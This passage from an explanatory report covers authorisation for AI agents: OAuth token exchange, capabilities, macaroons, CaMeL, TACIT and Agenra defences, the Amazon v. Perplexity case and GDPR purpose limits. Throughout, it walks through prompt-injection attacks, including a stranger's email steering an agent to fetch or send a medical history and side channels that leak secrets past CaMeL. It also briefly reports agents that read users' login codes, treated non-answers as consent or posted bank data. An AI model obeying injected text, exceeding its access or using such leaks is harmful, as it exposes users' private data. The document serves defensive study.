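The patient is still the subject. The outer "act" names the booking tool, which is acting now, and the inner one names the agent that called it. The archive can log the whole chain, but when deciding whether to release the letter it may consider only the current actor and the token's top-level fields, because Jones and colleagues include earlier actors purely for information. The archive therefore relies on the booking tool or the authorisation server to have rejected the patient's agent if it was untrusted. The "act" field is also optional, and without it the archive may be unable to tell that anyone but the patient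 was involved. Each exchange requires a request to the authorisation server, which some other designs avoid by letting the holder of a token narrow its permissions directly.

Inside the hospital, one request may pass through many small programs. An access token for referral letters works for any number of requests until it expires, so an attacker who finds one in a log file or crash report could use it to fetch a different letter. Transaction tokens, themselves still an Internet-Draft, address this problem. The service that receives the agent's request exchanges the access token for one that carries the patient's identity, information about the caller, the details of the transaction and a unique transaction number. The internal programs accept the new token only for that transaction, and an attacker cannot alter the details.

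A transaction token comes close to tying access to a task, because it could name a single referral letter instead of a class of documents. But the details come from the agent's request. If the agent asks for the full medical history and its access token allows that, the transaction token will carry "full history" unchanged from one program to the next. This protects the request from tampering after it arrives, but doesn't help if the agent should not have made it.

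The calendar company and the hospital run separate authorisation servers. Kasselman and colleagues point to further drafts that let an agent exchange a token from one server for a signed grant that it can present to another. The second server has to trust the first. A large company can arrange this with its suppliers, but a patient will more likely have to approve each connection herself.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, adapts the framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform signs a statement that identifies the agent, and the agent presents it to the data holder's authorisation server to obtain an access token. The data holder establishes trust in the platform's issuer once instead of registering every agent, but it then depends on the platform to tell the agents apart.

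### What the model may see, and what a click is worth

Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, including any the agent may need for tools and services. The model doesn't need them. To fetch the referral letter, it returns text that names a tool and supplies some details, and the surrounding program attaches the token and makes the call. If the token were in the text the model works from, a message in the patient's inbox could instruct the model to copy the token into an email. If it were a bearer token, the recipient could then use it from his own computer until it expired.

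The IETF draft says the rule also stops the model from using the credentials, but this is true only in a narrow sense. A model that has followed the stranger's instructions can still tell the program to request the full history, and the program will attach a valid token. The rule does prevent the stranger from taking the token, so he has to work through the agent and its tools while it is running, and the hospital's log will show the agent's name beside each request. One-time login codes are credentials too, so an agent breaks the rule if its model reads them in the user's inbox, as Instinct's seems to have done.

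Many agents pause before a sensitive step and ask the user to confirm it by clicking a button, such as "Send the referral letter?" Under the draft, an agent must not treat that click as sufficient authorisation. It must use the confirmation to obtain a grant from the authorisation server, so that the hospital can verify the authorisation.

The button is part of the agent's own software, which could describe the action misleadingly, record a refusal as consent, or go ahead without an answer, as Annica Benning says Instinct did with her swimsuit order. In each case the hospital would receive the same assurance as if the patient had agreed. Kasselman and colleagues suggest a protocol called CIBA, in which the authorisation server contacts the patient directly, for instance through an authenticator app on her phone. The agent triggers the request, but the patient's answer goes straight to the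 server.

The IETF draft acknowledges that CIBA suits only some situations. The client has to start the process, which fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises partway through a task. A secure channel also doesn't guarantee an informed answer. If the notification names only a scope, the patient is no better able to judge the request than Alice was when her assistant wanted to book a park.

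### A valid token and an abandoned task

Kasselman and colleagues define an identity system for agents as one that gives the right agent access to the right resources at the right time "for the right reason". Their draft includes mechanisms to control which agent gets access, to which resources and when, but none to check the reason.

The IETF draft calls the user's task a mission. It expects a planning step to translate the mission into the resources the agent needs before the agent requests access, but leaves the method out of scope. In practice the language model will often do this planning, so a prompt injection that misleads the model could also change what the agent requests. The draft advises agents to request the minimum access that the task requires, but the authorisation server has no description of the task to check the request against.

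The audit log has the same gap. It must record at least the agent, the user, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time, any risk signals that influenced the decision, and any later revocation with its cause, but it need not record the reason for the access. An investigator could learn from the log that the patient's agent opened her history at 14:03 under a valid token, but not why it did so.

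Suppose the hospital has implemented everything in the draft, and the patient has approved "records.read". The agent might request the referral letter at 14:02, open the stranger's email, and then request the history at 14:03 with the same key and token. The token doesn't change when the agent stops working on the patient's task. An expiry at 14:10 limits how long the agent can keep making requests, but it could copy a medical file in seconds.

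Revocation helps once somebody has noticed a problem. Services can subscribe to alerts, such as a warning that an account has become riskier, and when they receive one they must stop honouring the affected tokens without undue delay. An ordinary-looking request from an authenticated agent might not trigger an alert.

Leaving the task out is defensible for a standard, because two companies that check the same signature will get the same answer but might disagree about whether a rebooking requires a medical history. A data holder that wants to check the reason for a request also has to know who is giving it, which identity and delegation establish.

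### Amazon v. Perplexity

All of this assumes that the agent's maker wants websites to recognise it. On 4 November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an agent called the Assistant. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person, in violation of Amazon's terms of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

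Smith (2026), writing for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, describes how the agent works. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer. When the user asks its Assistant to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon's servers communicate only with the user's browser. This arrangement has no equivalent of the token described above, which names the customer in one field and the agent in another.

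Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that his company's AI products could not enter the store, and it repeated this afterwards. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal the Assistant. Such a string would have allowed Amazon to block the Assistant, though it is far weaker evidence than a signed credential because any program can send any text. The companies also disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first identified and blocked the Assistant.

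Amazon maintains that a customer cannot let a third party into Amazon's computers if Amazon objects. It relied on a 2016 case in which Facebook sued Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's social media contacts on a single page. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held there that a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users voluntarily shared their credentials. Amazon argued that the Assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so its actions are Perplexity's own. It also said that the agent created security risks and might not choose the best price or delivery option for a customer.

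Perplexity replied that its computers never accessed Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout without Apple itself visiting the shop. It argued that any intent behind the agent's actions belonged to the user who gave the instructions. It also questioned Amazon's motives, saying in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. Amazon has had its own agent products since 2025.

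The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, thought the case was close but sided with Amazon. On 9 March 2026 she granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending the outcome of the case. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had. She also noted that the Assistant sent customers' private account information to Perplexity's servers.

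The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law at issue, applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. Judge Smith concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant as her tool, and that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to access by Perplexity. He distinguished the Power Ventures case partly because the earlier court had assumed, without examining the point, that the company accessed Facebook. He added that courts must read ambiguities in a criminal statute against liability, and that Amazon's interpretation might expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. He also found the evidence of harm unpersuasive. Only one of the security risks cited by Amazon's expert involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon.

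EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as correct on the law and the technology because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The court did not need to decide whether a user's permission overrides a website's objection, because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed anything. It also left open whether Perplexity might be liable on different facts or under other kinds of law. In a footnote, Smith wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon could presumably forbid customers to use undisclosed agents and close the accounts of those who did, which would penalise the customer, as happened with Resy.

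The court treats the agent as the user's tool, whereas the draft by Kasselman and colleagues gives the agent its own identity, which the data holder must consider. These views are in tension but compatible, because a court may hold the user responsible for an access while the access log still shows that software carried it out.

The best reason for an agent's maker to resist identifying it is that a website can then refuse the agent on any grounds, including to protect a competing product. The draft also leaves data holders free to refuse an agent that has proved its identity. A duty to identify agents would be easier to defend if it came with some limit on refusing them just because they are agents, but neither the draft nor the ruling includes such a limit.

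In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Konnath (2026) in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Comet out and left the August ruling in place. Amazon then amended its complaint, alleging that Perplexity had told the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported the allegation on 21 September, along with Amazon's decision to block Meta's agent Muse from its store.

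Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the amended complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, concerning the conduct of Perplexity employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, which came to light on 1 December, the judge dismissed parts of the lawsuit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove those claims. If it can show that Perplexity itself gained access to its computers, the court may have to decide whether the customer's permission was enough.

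## Limiting what an agent can reach: capability tokens and the CaMeL system

The patient who approved "records.read" in spring gave her agent a valid token for her whole file, and proving the agent's identity does not narrow that access. The hospital could give the agent access to less, or software around the agent could control where data go after the agent has read them. Designs of both kinds draw on capabilities, an older idea in computer security. One engineer became convinced that capabilities were necessary after an accident with a compiler.

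### The confused deputy

In about 1977 Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, lost its billing records. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the story with some details changed. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. When a customer named BILL as the file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

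The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters" because it used Tymshare's authority to save statistics and the customer's authority to save debugging output. It had no way to specify to the operating system which authority it was using.

The obvious fixes did not work well. The compiler could have refused to write output to any file in SYSX, but some people had good reason to send output there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

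Security researchers use the term "ambient authority" for permissions like the compiler's, which a program exercises by asking for something by name, without indicating which permission it relies on. The rebooking agent's "records.read" permission works the same way. It lets the agent read the history whether the idea of asking for it came from the patient or from a stranger's email.

A capability removes ambient authority by combining a resource's name with the right to use it. In Hardy's solution, Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer gives it another for the debugging output. A customer who may not write to the billing file has no capability for it to pass on, and typing the file's name does not make the compiler write to it. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, shows the same solution on a modern system. A small launcher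 program opens the output file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, a number that stands for that one open file. The compiler cannot reach another file by guessing a different number.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* proves in a formal model that capabilities are fundamentally different from ordinary lists of permissions.

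For the appointment, the hospital could issue a capability for the referral letter alone. The stranger's email can still mention the complete history, but mentioning it does not give the agent the right to open it. This works only as long as the agent holds no broader capability. If the patient also gives it one for the history, in case the clinic asks, a misled model can use that one instead. Hardy's compiler would always have used the right capability for each file because a programmer had fixed the choice in its code, but there is no such assurance that a language model will choose correctly.

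### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

Under token exchange, the program around the agent has to request a narrower token from the authorisation server. A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the server. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) builds it from HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short string used as a signature. Anyone with the key can recompute the signature, but someone without it cannot feasibly produce the right signature for a new message or work out the key from a signature.

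The hospital starts with a random identifier and a root key that only it knows, and computes a first signature. The patient's assistant software then adds two restrictions, which Birgisson and colleagues call caveats:

```
sig0 = HMAC(key,  id)
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "document = referral-letter")
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "time < 2026-12-10 14:10 UTC")
```

Each signature becomes the key for the next line. The agent's token contains the identifier, the two restrictions in readable form, and sig2, but not sig0 or sig1. When the agent presents the token, the hospital finds the root key for the identifier, recomputes all three signatures in order, and compares the last one with the token's sig2. It then checks both restrictions by confirming that the agent is asking for the referral letter and that the hospital's clock shows a time before 14:10.

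Suppose the stranger's message leads the agent to delete the first restriction. The hospital would then compute HMAC(sig0, "time < 2026-12-10 14:10 UTC"), which does not match sig2. The agent would need sig0 to supply the matching value, and it cannot derive sig0 from sig2. If it deletes the second restriction instead, it needs sig1, which it doesn't have either.

The agent can add restrictions, because it holds sig2 and can use it as the next key. Doing so cannot widen its access, because every restriction must hold at once. A token with both "document = referral-letter" and "document = full-history" gives access to neither document, and adding a later time limit leaves the earlier one in force.

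All this fails if the agent can get the original token with sig0 in it, so the assistant software has to keep that token away from the model. A macaroon is also a bearer credential, and only the service that issued it can verify it. Birgisson and colleagues concede that older systems with public-key certificates are just as expressive, and claim only that macaroons are more efficient and easier to adopt. Madden (2024), in slides on deploying macaroons, lists the lack of a formal standard as a reason not to use them, though a restriction can carry the usual OAuth fields, such as scope and expiry.

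A restriction can also require fresh proof from a third party. The hospital could issue a macaroon that works only with a current statement from the clinic's booking system that this patient has an appointment to move. The decision would then rest partly on an independent record, although that record would not show which documents the change requires. A restriction that read "purpose = rebooking" would be much weaker, because the hospital can test a restriction only against what it can observe about the request, and the agent would supply the stated purpose.

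### How CaMeL handles a request

A macaroon for the referral letter no longer protects the letter once the agent has read it. The Grok Bot posted its owner's bank balances to Slack without exceeding its read-only access at the bank. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) tracks data after the agent has fetched them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a defence against prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts, which are easiest to understand by following a single request.

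Suppose the patient writes, "Send my referral letter to the address in the clinic's latest email." A first language model, the planner, reads her request and a description of the available tools. It reads neither the letter nor the email. From the request alone, it writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

```python
letter  = get_document("referral letter")
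email   = get_latest_email("heart clinic")
address = ask_reader("Find the address for documents", email)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=letter)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. It fetches the letter and the email and stores them as variables, whose contents the planner never receives. In the third line, it passes the email to a second language model, the quarantined model, which has no tools. That model reads the email and returns an address. Whatever the email contains, the quarantined model can only set the value of the variable `address`.

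The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value that the program computes from others carries their history with it. For this request the labels might be:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| letter | The hospital's records | The patient and the clinic's booking desk |
| email | The patient's inbox | The patient and the clinic |
| address | The patient's inbox, through the quarantined model | The patient and the clinic |

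Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a small function that takes the tool's name, the values and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A sensible policy for `send_email` would allow the call only if the recipient is one of the attachment's permitted readers. The booking desk is a permitted reader of the letter, so the policy allows the call and the email is sent.

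Now suppose the latest email is from the stranger, disguised as one from the clinic. In it he asks for the complete medical history and gives his own address. The request for the history has no effect, because the planner finished the program before any model opened the email, and no line of the program fetches the history. But the quarantined model may well return the stranger's address. The interpreter then checks the letter's permitted readers, and the policy blocks the call because he is not one of them.

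The same arrangement should prevent much of the authorization drift that Cao and colleagues measured, because their lures were in the results of tool calls, which CaMeL's planner does not read. It does not protect against a planner that writes a program requesting too much data. If the program's first step were to fetch the full medical history, the interpreter would do so unless a policy forbade it.

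### Labels and classical capabilities

The "capability" in CaMeL's name means something different from Hardy's use of the term. Hardy's capability gives its holder the right to open a file with no further permission, and without it the file stays closed. CaMeL's labels describe values but grant no rights. A separate policy uses the labels to decide what is allowed, so they restrict nothing unless a policy is installed.

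*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the classical kind to agents in a system called TACIT. The agent writes its steps as code in the programming language Scala, and the code can reach files, networks and other programs only through capabilities it has been given. A compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code uses. The patient's history could arrive in a sealed container. The agent's code may apply a function to the contents, for instance to extract a referral number, but the function must use no capabilities, so it cannot write to a file or contact a server, and its result stays sealed. If the agent follows the stranger's message and writes code that mails the history out, the compiler rejects the code before it runs.

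TACIT lets the agent read hostile text and even be misled by it, whereas CaMeL keeps such text away from the model that plans. Both rely on the ordinary software around the model being trustworthy, including the compiler or interpreter and the tools. Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in task performance from making agents write code under TACIT's rules, but such a loss is the main objection to CaMeL.

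### The cost in completed tasks

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) independently reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated banking, travel and office tasks while some of the text they read contains planted instructions. They ran each of the sixteen banking tasks three times, with CaMeL's policies off and then on. Some of the attacked runs did not finish, so the last column covers only those that did.

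| Model | Policies | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |

Even without policies, almost every attack failed. In about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that the task did not require, so the planner would not have written it and separating the two models was enough. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks, but they also blocked nearly half of the tasks that the system completed without them. With only sixteen tasks, the margins of error are wide (18 of 48 is 37.5%, plus or minus about 27 percentage points), and the planted instructions come from a fixed list. An attacker who knew how CaMeL works would probably target the values that a plan passes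 along, which only the policies protect.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on the full benchmark succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL. Without attacks, that version completed 29 of 97 tasks, while the system the paper proposes completed 59. The figure of 29 may be low, because researchers have less reason to optimise a competitor's system than their own. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's loss of utility on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote that paper, also helped to create CaMeL. Differences in models, adapters and policies could explain some of the disagreement.

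Agents also complete fewer tasks under FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested FIDES's label policy on AgentDojo. Agents completed 33.2% of tasks under that policy and 62.5% under the researchers' own policy, which was based on where data came from. With only a simple built-in defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of results, they completed 83.7%. The choice of rules therefore matters a great deal, but even the better policy lowered the completion rate by about 21 percentage points compared with the simple defence.

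Some of the loss is hard to avoid, because some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text. One banking task tells the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. An agent must refuse this task if its policy forbids untrusted text from determining a payment. Garby and colleagues built an agent in which a program can explicitly mark a value from untrusted text as trusted. It completed more tasks, but the attack succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on a task of this kind, where the attacker had replaced the file with a forged payment request. CaMeL's original evaluation also included a successful attack of this type. Such attacks can succeed because labels cannot distinguish a forged bill from a genuine one if both arrive in the same file.

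CaMeL also requires models to read and write more text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo tasks and found that the median task took 2.8 times as much input and 2.7 times as much output with CaMeL as with no defence.

### Errors in the plan

A planner that never sees results has to write a branch of the program for each possible result in advance. For example, whether the clinic wants a referral letter, a list of current medicines or nothing at all may become clear only from its reply. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined CaMeL runs with the model MiniMax-M2.7 that blocked the attack but did not finish the user's task. The planner had usually written the code that gathers information but not the code that uses it, so the final message was often just a list of emails or the text of a bill.

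A more ingenious plan can be less secure. In one banking task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues found that in two of the runs without policies, the planner had written a loop that turned each instruction in the file into a tool call. This gave whoever wrote the file control over the tools, which separating the two models was supposed to prevent.

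CaMeL also checks its policies only when the interpreter reaches the call in question. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a company that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network. A plan without the approval step could run through a long investigation and fail at the end. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program against such rules before the first tool call and gives the planner an example of what would go wrong so that it can try again. It can also enforce requirements about later actions, such as that an agent must eventually close any incident ticket it opens.

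### Who writes the policies, and what they miss

Somebody has to write the policy that lets the booking desk read the referral letter. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) points out that researchers could write policies for the benchmark from a complete list of its tools and data. A hospital or a maker of personal assistants has no such list, because users connect new services and colleagues send unlabelled documents.

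One option is to ask the user whenever a policy refuses a call. Policies as strict as those in the banking tests would require her to answer often, and Odersky and colleagues warn that people who see many confirmation prompts stop paying attention to them. By the sixth prompt of the morning, the patient might approve the stranger's address without checking it.

Labels can also miss information that a program reveals without copying it. If an agent emails a colleague only when a patient's file contains a particular diagnosis, the email's arrival discloses the diagnosis through a side channel. CaMeL blocks this simple case because the decision to send depends on a protected value. Garby and colleagues describe subtler side channels that it does not block. CaMeL updates labels only for the branch of a program that runs, so the skipped branch can reveal information. The interpreter also runs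 inside an ordinary retry loop that nothing tracks, and each policy refusal can reveal a little about a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal more.

Labels can be lost when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both handled the instruction as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planner treated the whole request as the user's own words and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending untrusted values through a separate channel, so that the receiving planner never reads them. On a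 benchmark of such arrangements, CaMeL in each agent stopped most attacks even without this channel. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channel.

### Agenra

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language and a reference monitor for conditions that a label listing permitted readers does not cover, such as how often the agent may send a letter and which of the permitted readers the user had in mind. In the paper's main example, a user wants the public parts of a private report sent to Alice once. The agent has to find her address, and text it reads while doing so may contain instructions to send the whole report, use another address or send the report again.

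Before the agent starts, the application installs these rules:

- The body of the message must come from a designated tool that removes the private fields.
- The recipient must be the address that a designated directory lookup returned for Alice.
- The agent may attempt to send one message.

The monitor checks a proposed send against the stored values, so the agent cannot submit the full report and describe it as the summary. It counts the attempt before the mail tool runs, even if the tool then fails, so the agent cannot disguise a second message as a retry. If a later lookup returns a different address, the monitor withdraws permission to send for the rest of the task. An application can also require human approval, which covers one exact call. The agent needs a new approval if it edits the summary or generates an identical one again. This makes each approval precise, but it probably does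 little to help a user who already sees too many prompts.

CaMeL can enforce the same conditions if somebody programs them. Shivakumar and colleagues implemented the task on both CaMeL's policy engine and their own, and both gave the right answer in all 416 test cases. The CaMeL version needed thirteen branches and nine pieces of changing state. The Agenra version needed three branches and one piece of changing state, with counting and address lookup built into the language. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote both versions themselves and did not measure how much effort each took.

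Agenra also checks whether earlier workflows still work when an application changes its permissions. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A, and someone widens the first to cover either file. If the agent then deletes A, the monitor uses up the first permission that fits, which is the widened one, and none is left for B. The change has broken a task that used to work, and it also lets the agent delete A twice. In a set of 51 changes that the researchers wrote, the checks approved all 21 that kept every earlier workflow intact and none of the other 30. An approved change can still be unsafe. For example, the checks approve raising the limit on messages to Alice from one to two, because everything that worked before still works.

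Machine-checked proofs cover the core of the monitor, assuming that the monitor handles one call at a time and that the surrounding software describes each tool correctly. The proofs do not cover whether the rules match what the user wanted. Agenra does not try to infer this from the user's request, and Shivakumar and colleagues write that the monitor "cannot enforce the missing rule" if the policy leaves out a requirement.

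Their own policy had such a gap. Its first version required the message body to be public but did not require it to come from the tool that removes private fields, so an agent could send Alice unrelated public text instead of the report. When they replayed calls recorded in trials with live agents, the original policy allowed five such messages. They added a rule about the body's origin, which rejected all five. An agent could still run an attacker's text through the approved tool and send the result. Preventing this took another rule.

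The hospital would face the same difficulty with the appointment. Its policy might let the agent read documents from the patient's file and send them once, only to the clinic, at an address from the hospital's directory. If nobody has written down that changing the date requires only the referral letter, the agent can send the clinic twenty years of medical history without breaking a rule.

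## Tying access to a purpose: the GDPR rule and two formal tests

The hospital's policy does not say that changing an appointment requires only the referral letter. That missing rule is a special case of one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018. The GDPR ties each use of personal data to a purpose and limits the data to what that purpose requires. It does not explain how a hospital, let alone a computer, can work out what a particular access was for. Computer scientists have proposed labelling data with the purposes it may serve, and checking whether someone pursuing the purpose would have made the access.

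### The rule in the GDPR

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For the patient's medical file, that is the hospital. Article 5, *Principles relating to processing of personal data*, requires controllers to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers call this purpose limitation. The next principle, data minimisation, requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes. Data Protection Hub's *Purpose Limitation (Article 5(1)(b) GDPR)* explains that the two are linked because nobody can assess necessity without a specified purpose.

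Controllers often want to use data for something new. If they have neither the person's consent nor a law that permits the new use, Article 6(4) tells them to consider, among other things:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which they collected the data, and in particular their relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, with special attention to sensitive kinds such as health data
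- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption, or replacing names with codes

The hospital compiled the patient's file to treat her. Using it to move an appointment with her heart specialist is closely linked to that purpose, and she would expect it, so the new use is probably compatible even though the data are sensitive. The agent's request for her full history therefore passes the compatibility test, and a hospital that applied only that test would release the whole file. But the request fails on minimisation, because moving an appointment doesn't require twenty years of diagnoses.

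Article 25(2) extends minimisation to default settings, so by default a controller may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit covers how much data it collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can access them. A hospital whose only scope for outside agents is "records.read" would struggle to justify that default, since many agents will only need to book an appointment. Where the GDPR applies, a default like the one that let Muse read push notifications raises a similar problem, because Meta would have to name a purpose that requires an agent to read every notification on a phone.

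Article 15 entitles the patient to a copy of her data, and she may send an agent to fetch it. If she did, the hospital could not refuse on the ground that rebooking requires less data. In this case she has asked only for a new appointment date, but the hospital cannot tell that from the token.

### Purposes set in advance, steps chosen later

A controller has to specify its purposes by the time it collects the data, before an agent has chosen its steps. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD)'s guidance *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) tells organisations to make sure that an agent carries out all the subtasks the processing requires and no others. It also acknowledges that this is difficult. A slightly different word in the model's output or a delay in one service can change the steps the agent takes, so a test before deployment may not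 reveal what data the agent will read next month.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns against describing the purpose of an agent's data use so broadly that it covers whatever the agent might do. In the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* of a January 2026 report, the ICO says organisations must have a clear purpose for the information an agent uses, and should not give it access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". A broad purpose also means that the necessity test excludes very little. If the purpose is "managing the patient's affairs", almost any document in her file could be necessary, whereas "changing the date of one appointment" rules out nearly all of them.

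The organisations that the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access an agent should have at the start. Many wanted users to choose the data and systems for each purpose, and some suggested widening access as the agent proved reliable. Others preferred wide access from the beginning because context helps an agent perform better and personalise its results. The ICO accepts that too little access would limit what agents can do, but it still requires a justification for access that would be useful. That seems right for the hospital, because twenty years of records would give the agent more context without changing the appointment the patient gets.

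The ICO's report is not formal guidance, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*. In May the ICO (2026) listed dedicated guidance on agents among its plans for 2026/27. The ICO also applies a slightly different law. The UK's amended version of Article 5, also headed *Principles relating to processing of personal data*, compares a new use with the purposes for which "the controller collected the data". If the company behind an agent obtains records from a hospital and is a controller in its own right, the comparison would seem to start from the company's purposes rather than the hospital's, so it is especially important that the company does not define them loosely.

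### The people in the inbox

Article 5 protects data subjects whether or not they use the agent. The patient's inbox contains messages from relatives, colleagues and her children's teachers. She can let an agent read them, but she cannot consent on behalf of the senders, most of whom will never know it happened. The AEPD lists this exposure among the threats that arise even when processing is authorised. It gives emails and meeting minutes as typical sources of data about people unconnected with the task.

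The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when an organisation uses people's information without their knowledge. The organisation must be open about this use even if it has no direct relationship with those people and obtained their data elsewhere. An agent makes this duty harder to meet because it may seek out new information, or reuse what someone collected for another purpose, in ways its developers did not foresee. The employee's sister, who wrote to her on Signal, had no notice that Muse might read the message and no obvious person to ask.

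This protection has an important gap, because the GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activities. A patient who uses an assistant to manage her own correspondence is therefore probably not a controller with duties towards her correspondents. The company that supplies the assistant may still have such duties, and the hospital remains responsible for its own records. The AEPD excludes domestic use from its guidance, though it notes that such use may also have legal implications. Its advice fits better if the clinic, not the patient, runs the rebooking agent.

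### What the Spanish guidance recommends

The AEPD treats an agent as a means of processing data, not as a purpose in itself. It describes an agent that notices a trip in an employee's diary and then books transport and a hotel. An office assistant or a travel agency could do the same work, and the AEPD would apply the same analysis of purpose and data minimisation to all three. Automating a job therefore doesn't entitle an organisation to access more personal data. For example, software that changes a patient's appointment should not read the patient's full history if a human receptionist doing the same task should not.

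Several of the recommendations make more of the task predictable. An administrator can fix the main stages in advance and let the language model work out the details within each. The organisation can also list the services and data that the agent may reach for each kind of processing, on a need-to-know basis. In a clinic, the fixed stages might be to find the booking, confirm the referral, offer dates and save the change. The agent could choose how to word its messages and which dates to offer first, but no stage would let it open the medical history. These limits remove some of the flexibility that made the agent attractive, and a person would have to handle unusual requests.

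Minimisation can also apply to single operations. In the AEPD's example, an agent that answers email needs the text of a reply to check its spelling, but not the recipient's name. To send the reply, it needs the name but has no reason to analyse the text. Likewise, the rebooking agent could look for a free afternoon using only the times when the patient is busy, without the names of the people she is meeting.

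Sometimes an agent can get the fact it needs without accessing the underlying data. For example, to check whether an employee is on the guest list for an event, an organisation could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the list, which includes every other guest's details. Similarly, a hospital could offer a service that returns a referral's number and date, so that an agent does not have to open even the letter.

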